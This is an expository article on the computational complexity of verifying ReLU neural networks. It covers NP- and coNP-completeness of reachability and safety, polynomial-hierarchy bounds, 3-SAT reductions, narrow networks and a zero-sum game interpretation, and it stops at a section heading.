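# Quantifier alternation in ReLU network verification and the polynomial hierarchy

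## ReLU networks, verification questions and the polynomial hierarchy

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and returns the result, or zero if the result is negative. Such networks classify images and choose actions for controllers, sometimes in settings where a wrong output is dangerous. Verifying a network means deciding whether its outputs meet a stated condition for some, or for all, of the inputs in a permitted range. Computational complexity theory studies how the effort grows with the size of the network. It sorts questions into classes by the time or memory needed to answer them. One family of classes, the polynomial hierarchy, sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their statement.

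The same condition can be written with different numbers of alternations. For example, the condition "the output is at least α", for some fixed number α, can be stated without quantifiers by computing the nodes layer by layer and comparing the result with α. It can also be stated with quantifiers. The maximum of a and 0 is at least α exactly when some choice between the two reaches α, and a negative weight in a later layer turns that maximum into a minimum, which reaches a bound only if every choice reaches it. Along these lines, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*, read the output of a network as the value of a two-player game, and the condition then has about one alternation per layer. By that count, a network with twenty layers would seem to belong about twenty levels up the hierarchy. Both statements hold for exactly the same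 inputs, so it remains to determine which one fixes the difficulty.

### A network in numbers

A layer takes a vector x and returns max(Wx + b, 0), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and the maximum applies to each coordinate. A network passes the output of each layer to the next. Weights and biases are rational numbers throughout. Bollig (2026) encodes each of them as a binary numerator and denominator in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, so the size of a network can be measured in bits.

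Gaubert and Vlassopoulos work through a small example with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

h₁ = max(7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42, 0)

h₂ = max(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 33, 0)

y = max(2h₁ − 5h₂ + 7, 0)

At the input (10, 10), the first hidden sum is 70 − 80 + 42 = 32 and the second is −10 − 20 + 33 = 3. Both are positive and pass through unchanged, so the output is 64 − 15 + 7 = 56. At (0, 0), the hidden values are 42 and 33, so the sum at the output node is 84 − 165 + 7 = −74 and the node returns 0. At (10, 20), both hidden sums are negative (−48 and −17), so both hidden nodes return 0 and only the output bias remains, giving y = 7.

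A node is on when its sum is positive and off when it returns zero. As long as no node switches, the output is a linear expression in the inputs. Around (10, 10), where all three nodes are on, the output is 19x₁ − 6x₂ − 74.

Conventions differ on how to count depth and how to treat output nodes. Depth here is the number of layers that compute something, so the example has depth two. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos also count the inputs and call such a network three-layer. Some authors let the output nodes return their sum without applying the maximum, so outputs can be negative. This choice does not matter for complexity, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0), so two ReLU nodes and a subtraction can replace a node that skips the maximum.

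### Reachability and safety

Most verification questions fix a set A of permitted inputs and a set B of outputs, each given by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. The reachability question is whether some permitted input has its output in B, or in symbols

∃x (x ∈ A and N(x) ∈ B),

where N(x) is the output of the network at x. The safety question is whether all permitted inputs have their outputs in B:

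∀x (if x ∈ A then N(x) ∈ B).

In a typical safety question about an image classifier, A is the set of all images within a small distance of a given image, and B is the set of outputs that correspond to the given image's label.

For the example network, let A be the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 10. Some input in A gives an output of at least 100, and a single example proves it. At (10, 0) the hidden values are 112 and 23, so the output is 224 − 115 + 7 = 116. All inputs in A give outputs below 120, but proving this requires an argument about the whole square. Raising x₁ raises h₁, which has a positive output weight, and lowers h₂, which has a negative one, so for each x₂ the output is largest at x₁ = 10. On that edge the hidden sums are 112 − 8x₂ and 23 − 2x₂, which are both positive for x₂ up to 10, so the output is 116 − 6x₂. Its maximum is 116, at x₂ = 0.

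Safety is the complement of reachability in the sense that "all outputs are below 120" is true exactly when "some output is at least 120" is false. If B consists of several inequalities, an input violates safety if it breaks at least one of them, so the complement of a safety question with m inequalities is the disjunction of m reachability questions. These questions must allow strict inequalities, because negating "at most" gives "more than". Neither the disjunction nor the strict inequalities change the complexity class.

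### P, NP, coNP and completeness

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps at most polynomial in the question's length in bits. Evaluating a ReLU network at a given rational input and comparing the output with α is in P, because the exact fractions computed in each layer also have polynomial length.

A question is in NP if every instance with the answer yes has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true under some assignment of truth values. An assignment that makes the formula true is the certificate. A question is in coNP if every instance with the answer no has such a certificate. Whether a formula is true under every assignment is a question in coNP, because a single assignment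 that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no. Whether NP and coNP are the same class is an open problem.

Using the input as a certificate does not by itself show that reachability is in NP, because the input is a list of real numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that guessing real values is not even effective without a bound on the size of their representation.

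A reduction from question Q to question R is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of Q into an instance of R with the same answer. We can then answer Q by translating it and running an algorithm for R, so R is at least as hard as Q, apart from the time the translation takes. R is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Membership puts an upper bound on R's difficulty, and hardness puts a lower bound on it.

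A reduction between two problems is also a reduction between their complements, so a problem is NP-complete exactly when its complement is coNP-complete. The following three works therefore report the same fact, although their classifications appear to disagree. Sälzer and Lange classify reachability as NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies the corresponding question about every permitted input as coNP-complete, and adds that this is what complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify (a complete verifier always returns the right answer, given enough time). The summary table in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists reachability as NP-complete and safety as coNP-complete.

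### Alternation and the polynomial hierarchy

A quantified Boolean formula puts "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) in front of a formula with true-or-false variables. The order can matter. Let ψ(u, v) be the formula "u and v differ", or (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v). Then

∀u ∃v ψ(u, v) is true, since v can be the opposite of u, and

∃v ∀u ψ(u, v) is false, since v must now take one value that differs from both true and false.

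The choice of v may depend on u in the first formula but not in the second. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind can be swapped without changing the meaning, so what matters is the number of blocks, where a block is a run of variables under quantifiers of one kind. An alternation is a change from one kind of block to the other. Usage varies here too, and *The Polynomial Hierarchy* (Obiedkov, 2025) uses "k alternations" to mean k blocks, and therefore k − 1 changes.

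The polynomial hierarchy extends the certificates of NP to several blocks. A question is in Σ_k^P, for a fixed number k, if its yes-instances w are those for which

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ … c_k : V(w, c₁, …, c_k),

where the quantifiers alternate, each c_i is a string of length at most polynomial in the length of w, and V is a check that runs in polynomial time. Π_k^P has the same definition with ∀ as the first quantifier. With k = 1 these are NP and coNP. The complement of a Σ_k^P question is always in Π_k^P, because negation flips every quantifier, and both classes at level k lie inside both classes at level k + 1.

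One of Obiedkov's examples is the problem of deciding whether a given Boolean formula has no shorter equivalent. This holds exactly when, for every shorter formula, there is an assignment on which the two disagree. The shorter formula and the assignment both have polynomial length, and checking that the two formulas disagree takes polynomial time, so this ∀∃ problem is in Π_2^P.

Proofs about networks often use an equivalent definition based on oracles. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step. Σ_2^P consists of the questions that an NP-style algorithm, which may guess a certificate, can settle in polynomial time with an oracle for NP. An oracle for coNP works equally well, because the algorithm can reverse its answers.

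PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy. It is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory and no limit on time. An algorithm can decide a quantified Boolean formula within this memory limit by trying both values of the first variable, then both values of the second, and so on, reusing the memory after each attempt. This works for any number of blocks, so PSPACE also covers formulas whose number of blocks grows with their length, whereas each level of the hierarchy allows only a fixed number of blocks, k.

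| Class | Shape of the question | A complete question |
|---|---|---|
| NP = Σ_1^P | ∃ | Is there an assignment that makes this formula true? |
| coNP = Π_1^P | ∀ | Do all assignments make this formula true? |
| Σ_2^P | ∃∀ | Is this ∃∀ Boolean formula true? |
| Π_2^P | ∀∃ | Is this ∀∃ Boolean formula true? |
| Σ_k^P | k alternating blocks, ∃ first | Is this Boolean formula with k such blocks true? |
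| PSPACE | any number of blocks | Is this quantified Boolean formula true? |

### What a prefix proves

A question is in Σ_k^P or Π_k^P by definition if it can be stated with k alternating blocks of quantifiers over short choices, followed by a polynomial-time check. The choices in a question about networks are real numbers, which may not have short descriptions, so the definition does not apply directly. Wurm addresses this with a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 about first-order logic over the real numbers with addition, order and rational constants, but no product of two variables. Deciding whether a sentence of this logic with k alternating blocks is true is complete for Σ_k^P if the sentence begins with ∃, and for Π_k^P if it begins with ∀. A ReLU network with fixed weights can be expressed in this logic because each node multiplies its inputs only by constants. One can therefore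 count quantifier blocks over real inputs in the same way as blocks over Boolean variables.

What the count yields is an upper bound on the difficulty of the question. It yields no lower bound, because another formula may say the same thing with fewer alternations. Bollig gives a pair of formulas that make a convenient illustration. The first expresses that between any two different real numbers there lies a third:

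∀x ∀y (if x < y then ∃z (x < z and z < y)).

The second names the number in the middle and has no need of z:

∀x ∀y (if x < y then x < ½x + ½y and ½x + ½y < y).

The first has two quantifier blocks and the second has one, although they impose the same condition on x and y. Anyone who looked only at the first would place it one level too high in the polynomial hierarchy. One can add any number of blocks by quantifying over variables that don't appear in the rest of the formula.

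Wurm claims more than this in his introduction, where he writes that a property of a network lies at the level its prefix dictates "and nowhere else". Sontag's theorem does not support this. It shows that the collection of all k-block sentences is hard, but the sentences that arise from one particular verification question are a small part of that collection and may be much easier. Wurm is more careful in his results, and several of the questions he studies have a two-block prefix but no hardness proof. One is whether every permitted input has a small perturbation that changes its classification (∀∃). Another is whether some patch of real-valued pixels forces the same classification whatever the rest of the image contains (∃∀). Both have second-level upper bounds, but either could turn out to be easier.

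To prove that a verification question is hard for level k, one gives a reduction that translates arbitrary k-block Boolean formulas into networks and specifications so that the answers agree. This makes the question harder than those at lower levels only if the levels differ, which nobody has proved. If Σ_k^P and Σ_{k+1}^P were equal for some k, every higher level would also equal Σ_k^P, and the hierarchy would be said to collapse to level k. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. Obiedkov writes that "Nobody knows" whether any of these classes are distinct from one another, from P or from PSPACE, but reports that most experts expect no collapse at any level. A paper that concludes that a Σ_2^P-complete question is harder than anything in NP is therefore tacitly assuming that the hierarchy does not collapse.

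The same rule applies to the layer-by-layer statement of "the output is at least α". Putting "there is a permitted x" in front of it places reachability at a level of the hierarchy that rises with the depth of the network, or in PSPACE if the depth may grow with the input. These upper bounds are correct but may be far from tight. If they were also lower bounds, the hierarchy would collapse to its first level, because reachability is in NP at every depth, and a proof that deep networks make it Σ_2^P-hard would therefore show that Σ_2^P equals NP.

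## One quantifier: why standard verification is NP-complete or coNP-complete

The activation pattern, which records whether each node is on or off, can replace the input as a certificate for reachability. It takes one bit per node, regardless of the number of layers. Given the right pattern, finding a suitable input is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

### The activation pattern as a certificate

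Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove membership in NP along these lines. Their algorithm guesses the pattern and then writes the network as a system of linear constraints, with one variable for each input and one for the value of each node. Let s be a node's weighted sum plus bias, and v the value the node returns. The constraints are

s ≥ 0 and v = s, if the pattern has the node on;

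s ≤ 0 and v = 0, if the pattern has the node off.

All of them are linear, because the weights are constants and s is a linear expression in the values of the previous layer. The algorithm adds the inequalities that define the permitted inputs A and the outputs B, then uses linear programming to decide whether the whole system has a solution.

If some permitted input has its output in B, the pattern of that input gives a solvable system, because the node values at that input satisfy every constraint. Conversely, the constraints force each node variable, layer by layer, to equal the value that the network computes from the input variables, so the input part of any solution is a permitted input with its output in B. When a sum is exactly zero, both cases apply, and the node returns 0 in each.

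The small network from earlier has hidden sums 7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42 and −x₁ − 2x₂ + 33 and output sum 2h₁ − 5h₂ + 7. Suppose we ask whether some input with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10 gives an output of at least 100. Each of the three nodes can be on or off, so there are eight patterns. If the first hidden node is off, h₁ is 0 and the output is at most 7, which rules out four patterns. If the output node is off, the output is 0, which rules out two more. The second hidden node cannot be off, because x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 30 for these inputs, so the node's sum is at least 3. The only remaining pattern has all three nodes on, and its system has the solution (10, 0) seen earlier.

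Each node adds two constraints, so the number of constraints grows linearly with the number of nodes, whatever the network's depth. Because every node has its own variable, the algorithm never has to multiply the weight matrices of successive layers.

Negating a safety condition produces strict inequalities, which linear programming cannot handle directly. The algorithm therefore replaces each strict inequality s < t with s ≤ t + z, using the same new variable z throughout, and minimises z subject to z ≥ −1, which ensures that a minimum exists. The strict inequalities have a solution exactly when this minimum is negative. If the output condition contains an "or", the algorithm also guesses which side holds. A certificate that a network is unsafe consists of an activation pattern and the name of the violated inequality.

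The same linear program bounds the number of bits an input needs. If the system for some pattern has a solution, we can find one by turning some of the inequalities into equations and setting any variable left free to 0. Cramer's rule then gives each remaining variable as a quotient of two determinants whose entries are coefficients of the system. These coefficients are rational, so the quotients are too, and the length of a determinant in bits is polynomial in the total length of its entries. Sälzer and Lange conclude that whenever the answer to a reachability question is yes, some rational input of polynomial length proves it.

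Some verifiers use mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. There the activation pattern appears as a list of variables z that are 0 or 1. For each node one writes s = v − u with v and u at least 0, and adds

v ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and u ≤ M⁻z,

where M⁺ and M⁻ limit how far the sum can rise above zero or fall below it. Setting z = 0 forces u = 0, so the node is on, and z = 1 forces v = 0, so it is off. Sälzer and Lange note that this encoding needs limits for every node, and in general these exist only if A bounds every input. Guessing the pattern first needs no such limits.

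The only thing to guess is which ReLU nodes are active. A network with r ReLU nodes has 2^r activation patterns, so for any fixed r an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time, regardless of the number of inputs.

### Errors in the first proofs

The 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced the verifier Reluplex included a proof that reachability is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange accept the result but find errors in both halves of the proof.

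To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues use the input itself as the certificate but don't bound its length. The bound from linear programming guarantees that if such an input exists, one of polynomial length does too, so guessing the input works.

To prove hardness, they translate Boolean formulas into networks. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an "or" of three literals, and a 3-CNF formula is an "and" of clauses. 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause, is NP-complete. The translated network has one input per Boolean variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Linear inequalities cannot exclude these values, because any linear inequality that holds at both 0 and 1 also holds at every number between them.

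Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values with a small subnetwork that computes

max(ε − x, 0) + max(x + ε − 1, 0)

for a small number ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that among the x between 0 and 1 only those within ε of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange show that every x between 0 and 1 passes. With ε = 0.1, for instance, x = 0.5 gives 0.

This error breaks the reduction, because every formula would count as satisfiable. In the form that Sälzer and Lange describe, a literal has the value x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation, and a clause counts as satisfied if its three literals add up to at least 1. When every input is ½, each literal is also ½ and each clause adds up to 1½, so every clause counts as satisfied.

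Their repair replaces the subnetwork with

max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½,

which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½. It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the output condition can demand exactly 0. Katz and colleagues repaired the reduction in a different way in a 2021 journal version, which according to Sälzer and Lange still lacks the bound on the length of the input. A third proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska in 2018, used the sign of a number as its truth value. That fails because signs do not carry over to sums: −3 and −1 have the same sign, but 2 − 3 and 2 − 1 do not.

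### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm gives a reduction that does not need to test whether each input is 0 or 1. It maps a 3-CNF formula φ with n variables and m clauses to a network M_φ. When every input is 0 or 1, M_φ outputs the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

The first hidden layer evaluates the literals. For a variable a with input z_a, let

α_a = 2 max(z_a − ½, 0) − 2 max(z_a − 1, 0)

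α_¬a = 2 max(½ − z_a, 0) − 2 max(−z_a, 0).

The value α_a is 0 up to z_a = ½, rises to 1 at z_a = 1 and stays there. The value α_¬a is 1 up to z_a = 0, falls to 0 at z_a = ½ and stays there. Each value is the difference between the outputs of two ReLU nodes. The subtraction is done by the weights of the next layer, since a ReLU node cannot return a negative number.

The second hidden layer evaluates the clauses. If s_C is the sum of the three literal values in clause C, let

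γ_C = max(s_C, 0) − max(s_C − 1, 0),

which is s_C capped at 1. This takes two more nodes per clause. A single output node adds up all the γ_C. Each variable has two literals with two nodes each, so the total is 4n + 2m + 1 nodes in addition to the inputs.

As an example, let φ = (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). With n = 3 and m = 2, the network has 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 nodes. At the input (0.7, 0.4, 0.8), the non-zero literal values are α_a = 0.4, α_¬b = 0.2 and α_c = 0.6. The literal c occurs in neither clause, so the clause sums are 0.4 and 0.2, and the output is 0.6. The table compares this input with three others. Rounding an input replaces each coordinate above ½ by 1 and all others by 0.

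| Input (a, b, c) | Clause sums | Output of M_φ | Rounded input | Clauses it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 and 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |

In every row the output is at most the number in the last column, and Wurm proves that this holds for all real inputs and all formulas. If the rounded input makes a clause false, it makes all three of its literals false. For a literal that is a variable a, z_a is at most ½ and α_a is 0. For a negation ¬a, z_a is above ½ and α_¬a is 0. The clause sum is therefore 0, and the clause adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1.

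The largest output of M_φ over all real inputs is thus the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. This maximum is m if φ is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise. Some input therefore gives an output of at least m exactly when φ is satisfiable. This reduces 3-SAT to reachability without restricting the inputs, so reachability is NP-hard. For safety, all inputs give an output of at most m − ½ exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so safety is coNP-hard.

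The last row of the table shows how M_φ handles the input that broke the earlier reduction. At z_a = ½, both α_a and α_¬a are 0, so the network treats a variable and its negation as both false. Setting z_a to ½ instead of 0 or 1 can only lower the output. This suits a reduction in which the inputs are chosen to make the output large, but it becomes an obstacle when the variables in an earlier quantifier block are chosen to make the output small.

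The same network settles other questions with a single universal block. Wurm defines

g_φ = max(M_φ − (m − 1), 0),

which is 0 at every input if φ is unsatisfiable, and takes both the values 0 and 1 if φ is satisfiable. Deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is therefore coNP-hard, because one can compare g_φ with a network that always returns 0. Monotonicity asks whether raising a certain input ever lowers the output. To show that this is hard, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and lets the network return max(g_φ − t, 0). Where g_φ is positive, raising t from 0 lowers the output, and where g_φ is 0, the output stays at 0. The network is monotone in t exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Both questions are also in coNP: a no-answer has a pair of inputs as a counterexample, and activation patterns certify it as before.

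### One hidden layer and one output

M_φ has two hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange need only one, with a single output, if each input lies between 0 and 1. Their network computes

y = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ max(1 − s_C, 0),

where the first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses, and s_C again adds up the three literals of a clause, now with the value x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. Each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes, so the hidden layer has 2n + m of them. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at an input of zeros and ones it is 0 exactly when every clause has a true literal. Some permitted input therefore gives y = n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Whether the output node applies the maximum makes no difference, because n/2 is positive.

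The limits on the inputs are necessary here, because without them a single large x_i could raise the first sum above n/2. Verification is also hard for other input sets, such as a very small ball around one image. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves this for any fixed threshold t and any fixed set S of inputs that contains an open set. It is coNP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output, with no maximum applied at the output, stays at or below t on all of S. Since S and t are fixed in advance, the difficulty comes from the network alone.

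Their reduction starts from a graph with integer weights on its edges, some of them negative. It is NP-complete to decide whether some set of vertices has a positive cut, meaning that the edges between the set and the other vertices have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

f(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|

over all edges, again with two ReLU nodes per absolute value. If x is 1 on a set of vertices and 0 elsewhere, f(x) is the weight of the cut around that set.

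Other inputs are combinations of such cuts with nonnegative coefficients. For example, let three vertices have w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = −2 and w₂₃ = −2. The cut around vertex 1 weighs 3 − 2 = 1, and the cut around vertices 1 and 2 weighs −2 − 2 = −4. The input (5, 2, 0) equals 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(1, 1, 0), and f(5, 2, 0) = 9 − 10 − 4 = −5, which is 3·1 + 2·(−4). Sorting the coordinates gives such a decomposition for every input, up to a constant added to all coordinates, which does not change f. So f is positive somewhere exactly when some cut has positive weight.

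The network has no biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If f is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding biases can move the origin to any point in S. Certifying an image within a smaller radius is thus no easier in the worst case.

Sälzer and Lange had already proved hardness for a version of the case with one hidden layer and one output, with inputs between 0 and 1 and an exact output value, although Froese and colleagues describe the case as open before their paper. The newer theorem shows that hardness holds for every full-dimensional input set.

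Froese and colleagues also study surjectivity, whose natural statement has two quantifier blocks. A network with one output is surjective if for every real number y there is an input x with output y. This ∀∃ condition suggests Π_2^P, but for one hidden layer and one output, again without the maximum at the output, the problem is only NP-complete. Removing the biases of the hidden layer does not affect surjectivity, and a network without biases is surjective exactly when it takes both a positive and a negative value, since scaling the inputs then produces all the others. Two existential conditions on inputs therefore replace the quantifier over y. Froese and colleagues suspect that the problem may be Π_2^P-complete with two or more outputs, but they have no proof.

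Reachability remains NP-hard under some restrictions on the weights. For any positive rational numbers c and d, Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, if some nodes may use the identity function instead of ReLU. It is also NP-hard for pure ReLU networks in which each node has at most two non-zero incoming weights. In both theorems, each inequality in the specification involves only one input or one output.

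### Narrow networks

All of these reductions use one input per Boolean variable or graph vertex, and their layers grow with the formula or graph. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks that grow only in depth, with four nodes per hidden layer and a single input x between 0 and 1.

When the network has only one input, a single number must encode the whole assignment. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, and the first binary digit jumps at ½. With the digits 1 and 3, the first digit is 1 for numbers from ¼ to ½ and 3 for numbers from ¾ to 1, so the function that reads it can rise gradually between ½ and ¾. After reading the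 digit d, the network replaces x by 4x − d, which moves the next digit to the front, and adds d·4⁻ⁿ to put the old digit at the end. From 7/16 this gives 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, whose digits are 3 and 1. After n steps, x returns to its original value.

A second number p records the unsatisfied clauses. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p by ¾ + p/4. It then reads the digits of x and subtracts ¾ at the first true literal of the clause. If no literal is true, the ¾ remains, and the division by 4 at each later clause moves it to a lower digit. At the end, p is 0 exactly when every clause is satisfied. The network needs three nodes per layer to keep x and p while computing with them, so width 3 suffices for NP-completeness if the question concerns only inputs that encode assignments.

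Verification allows every x between 0 and 1, so the network also has to reject numbers that encode nothing. To recognise them, Bournez and colleagues start from the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 for ¼ ≤ x < ½,

F(x) = 4x − 3 for ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1,

F(x) = 1 for all other x between 0 and 1.

F removes a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends everything else to 1, where it stays, since F(1) = 1. Applying F n times gives 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ encodings of length n. For 7/16, the first application gives 3/4 and the second gives 0. For 0.3, the results are 0.2 and then 1. F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network uses a continuous version with steep slopes in place of the jumps. This version also returns 0 for inputs near some shorter encodings, and another subnetwork replaces those inputs with valid digits. A fourth node in each layer carries the test result until the network has processed the clauses.

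Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, because the network computes a monotone function with polynomially many linear pieces. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1. The width-4 construction requires exact arithmetic, because the continuous version of F needs exponentially steep slopes and the input encodes n variables in 2n binary digits, so a 32-bit input could hold only 16 variables.

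*Iterated Narrow Networks*, whose three authors also worked on the fractal construction, proves a similar result in a different way. It considers feedforward networks of width 4 with four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1. The permitted inputs and the target outputs are convex sets given by rational linear inequalities. Deciding whether the network maps some permitted input into the target set is NP-complete. In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine and stores its tape in the same base-4 digits. A continuous function that maps every input to a valid encoding must map them all to the same one, so the network detects invalid digits instead. Its fourth coordinate becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it stays positive.

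The same paper also covers the case where a block of width 4 runs repeatedly on its own output, up to T times. The problem is NP-complete if T is written as a string of T marks, because the repeated block is then no larger than an ordinary deep network. If T is written in binary, a short description can stand for exponentially many layers, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on the number of repetitions, the problem is undecidable.

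### Few inputs, approximate answers and random noise

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) identifies a restriction that does make verification easier. For networks with one hidden layer, safety can be decided in time polynomial in the number N of hidden nodes if the number n of inputs, the number of outputs and the sets A and B are all fixed.

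Their algorithm exploits the fact that most activation patterns never occur. Each hidden node switches on one side of a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. N hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. No node switches inside a region, so the network is linear there, and one linear program per region and output inequality settles the question. With two inputs and 100 hidden nodes there are at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

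With ten inputs, the bound is about 1.9 × 10¹³. Besides the time for the linear programs, the running time in the theorem contains the factor N^(n+2), so the exponent is 786 for an image of 784 pixels. Ferlez and Shoukry conclude that verification is not in itself hard as a function of network size. That holds for the networks they treat, but the single-input networks of Bournez and colleagues show that fixing the number of inputs does not make verification easy when the depth may grow. For a fixed number of inputs, the difficulty therefore depends on the number of layers.

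Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar theorem for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Every function that a ReLU network computes has such a form, but this does not give an efficient algorithm for deep networks in general. A two-level lattice network has to list each of its linear functions, and the number of different linear functions that a deep network combines can be exponential in its number of nodes.

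The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Bournez and colleagues use Johan Håstad's theorem that, for every η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-CNF formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + η of the clauses. The largest output of M_φ equals the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy, so it is NP-hard to tell whether that output is m or at most (7/8 + η)m. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the maximum of a ReLU network to within, say, five per cent. Bournez and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the minimum output of networks of width 3 on encoded inputs, and extend it to width 4 for all inputs between 0 and 1.

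Wurm reports a 2026 result by Soltanalian which shows that hard networks are not just rare exceptions that a little noise would make easy to verify. If independent Gaussian noise, clipped and rounded, is added to every weight and bias, no verifier that always answers correctly runs in expected polynomial time, unless NP is contained in BPP. The simplex method for linear programming, by contrast, takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs but polynomial time on average once small random errors disturb them.

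BPP is the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the error probability arbitrarily small, so BPP, like P, counts as a class of practically solvable questions. If BPP contained NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level or lower.

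The network M_φ suggests why noise does not help, at least when it is small. When inputs are restricted to values between 0 and 1, the largest output is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise. If the noise on each weight stays below a bound that shrinks only polynomially with n and m, no output changes by more than ¼, so the threshold m − ½ still separates the two cases. A fast verifier for noisy networks would then give a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT: build M_φ, add noise, run the verifier, and stop it after three times its expected running time. The algorithm would fail to answer with probability at most 1/3 and otherwise answer correctly, which would put 3-SAT, and therefore all of NP, in BPP.

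Soltanalian's theorem concerns noise added to a worst-case network and verifiers that must decide every instance. It does not rule out verifiers that sometimes return no answer, or fast exact verification of networks produced by ordinary training.

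## Writing the output condition layer by layer with alternating quantifiers

Using the activation pattern, reachability can be stated with one block of quantifiers. The statement with about one alternation per layer comes from a game that Gaubert and Vlassopoulos constructed in December 2025. One player, Max, tries to maximize a payoff that the other, Min, tries to minimize, and when both play optimally, the expected payoff is the network's output. In a talk on the same construction, *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum, Turn-Based, Stopping Games*, Vlassopoulos presents it as a way to understand the mathematical structure of networks that people mostly treat as black boxes.

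### The rules of the game

Play starts at the output and moves one layer at a time towards the inputs. Each node i has two states, i⁺ and i⁻. Max moves at i⁺ and Min at i⁻. The player to move either stops, which ends the game with no further rewards, or continues, which brings a reward and takes the game to a random node one layer closer to the inputs.

The weights and biases of the network fix the details. Let b_i be the bias of node i, and w_ij the weight with which node i takes in the value of node j. We count all payments from Max's side, so a negative payment goes from Max to Min. Continuing pays b_i at i⁺ and −b_i at i⁻. The game then moves to node j with probability |w_ij|/γ_i, where

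γ_i = Σ_j |w_ij|

is the sum of the absolute weights, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If w_ij is positive, the new state has the same sign as the old one and the same player moves again. If w_ij is negative, the sign changes and the other player takes over. When play reaches an input x_j, the game ends with a terminal reward of x_j in the state x_j⁺ and −x_j in the state x_j⁻.

The number γ_i also serves as a discount factor: the game multiplies every payment after the move by γ_i. Discount factors are usually below 1, so later payments count for less. Here they may exceed 1, which is harmless because the game ends after at most one move per layer. The network from the earlier sections, with hidden nodes h₁ and h₂ and output y, has discount factors 2 + 5 = 7 at y, 7 + 8 = 15 at h₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 at h₂. The product of the largest factors in each layer is 7 · 15 = 105, and Gaubert and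 Vlassopoulos show that if no input changes by more than 1, the output changes by at most this product. The bound is loose for this network, where the largest such change is 30.

A node whose incoming weights are all zero would have γ_i = 0 and no transition probabilities. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos exclude such nodes without loss of generality, because each one outputs a constant that one can add to the biases of the next layer.

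### Why the value equals the output

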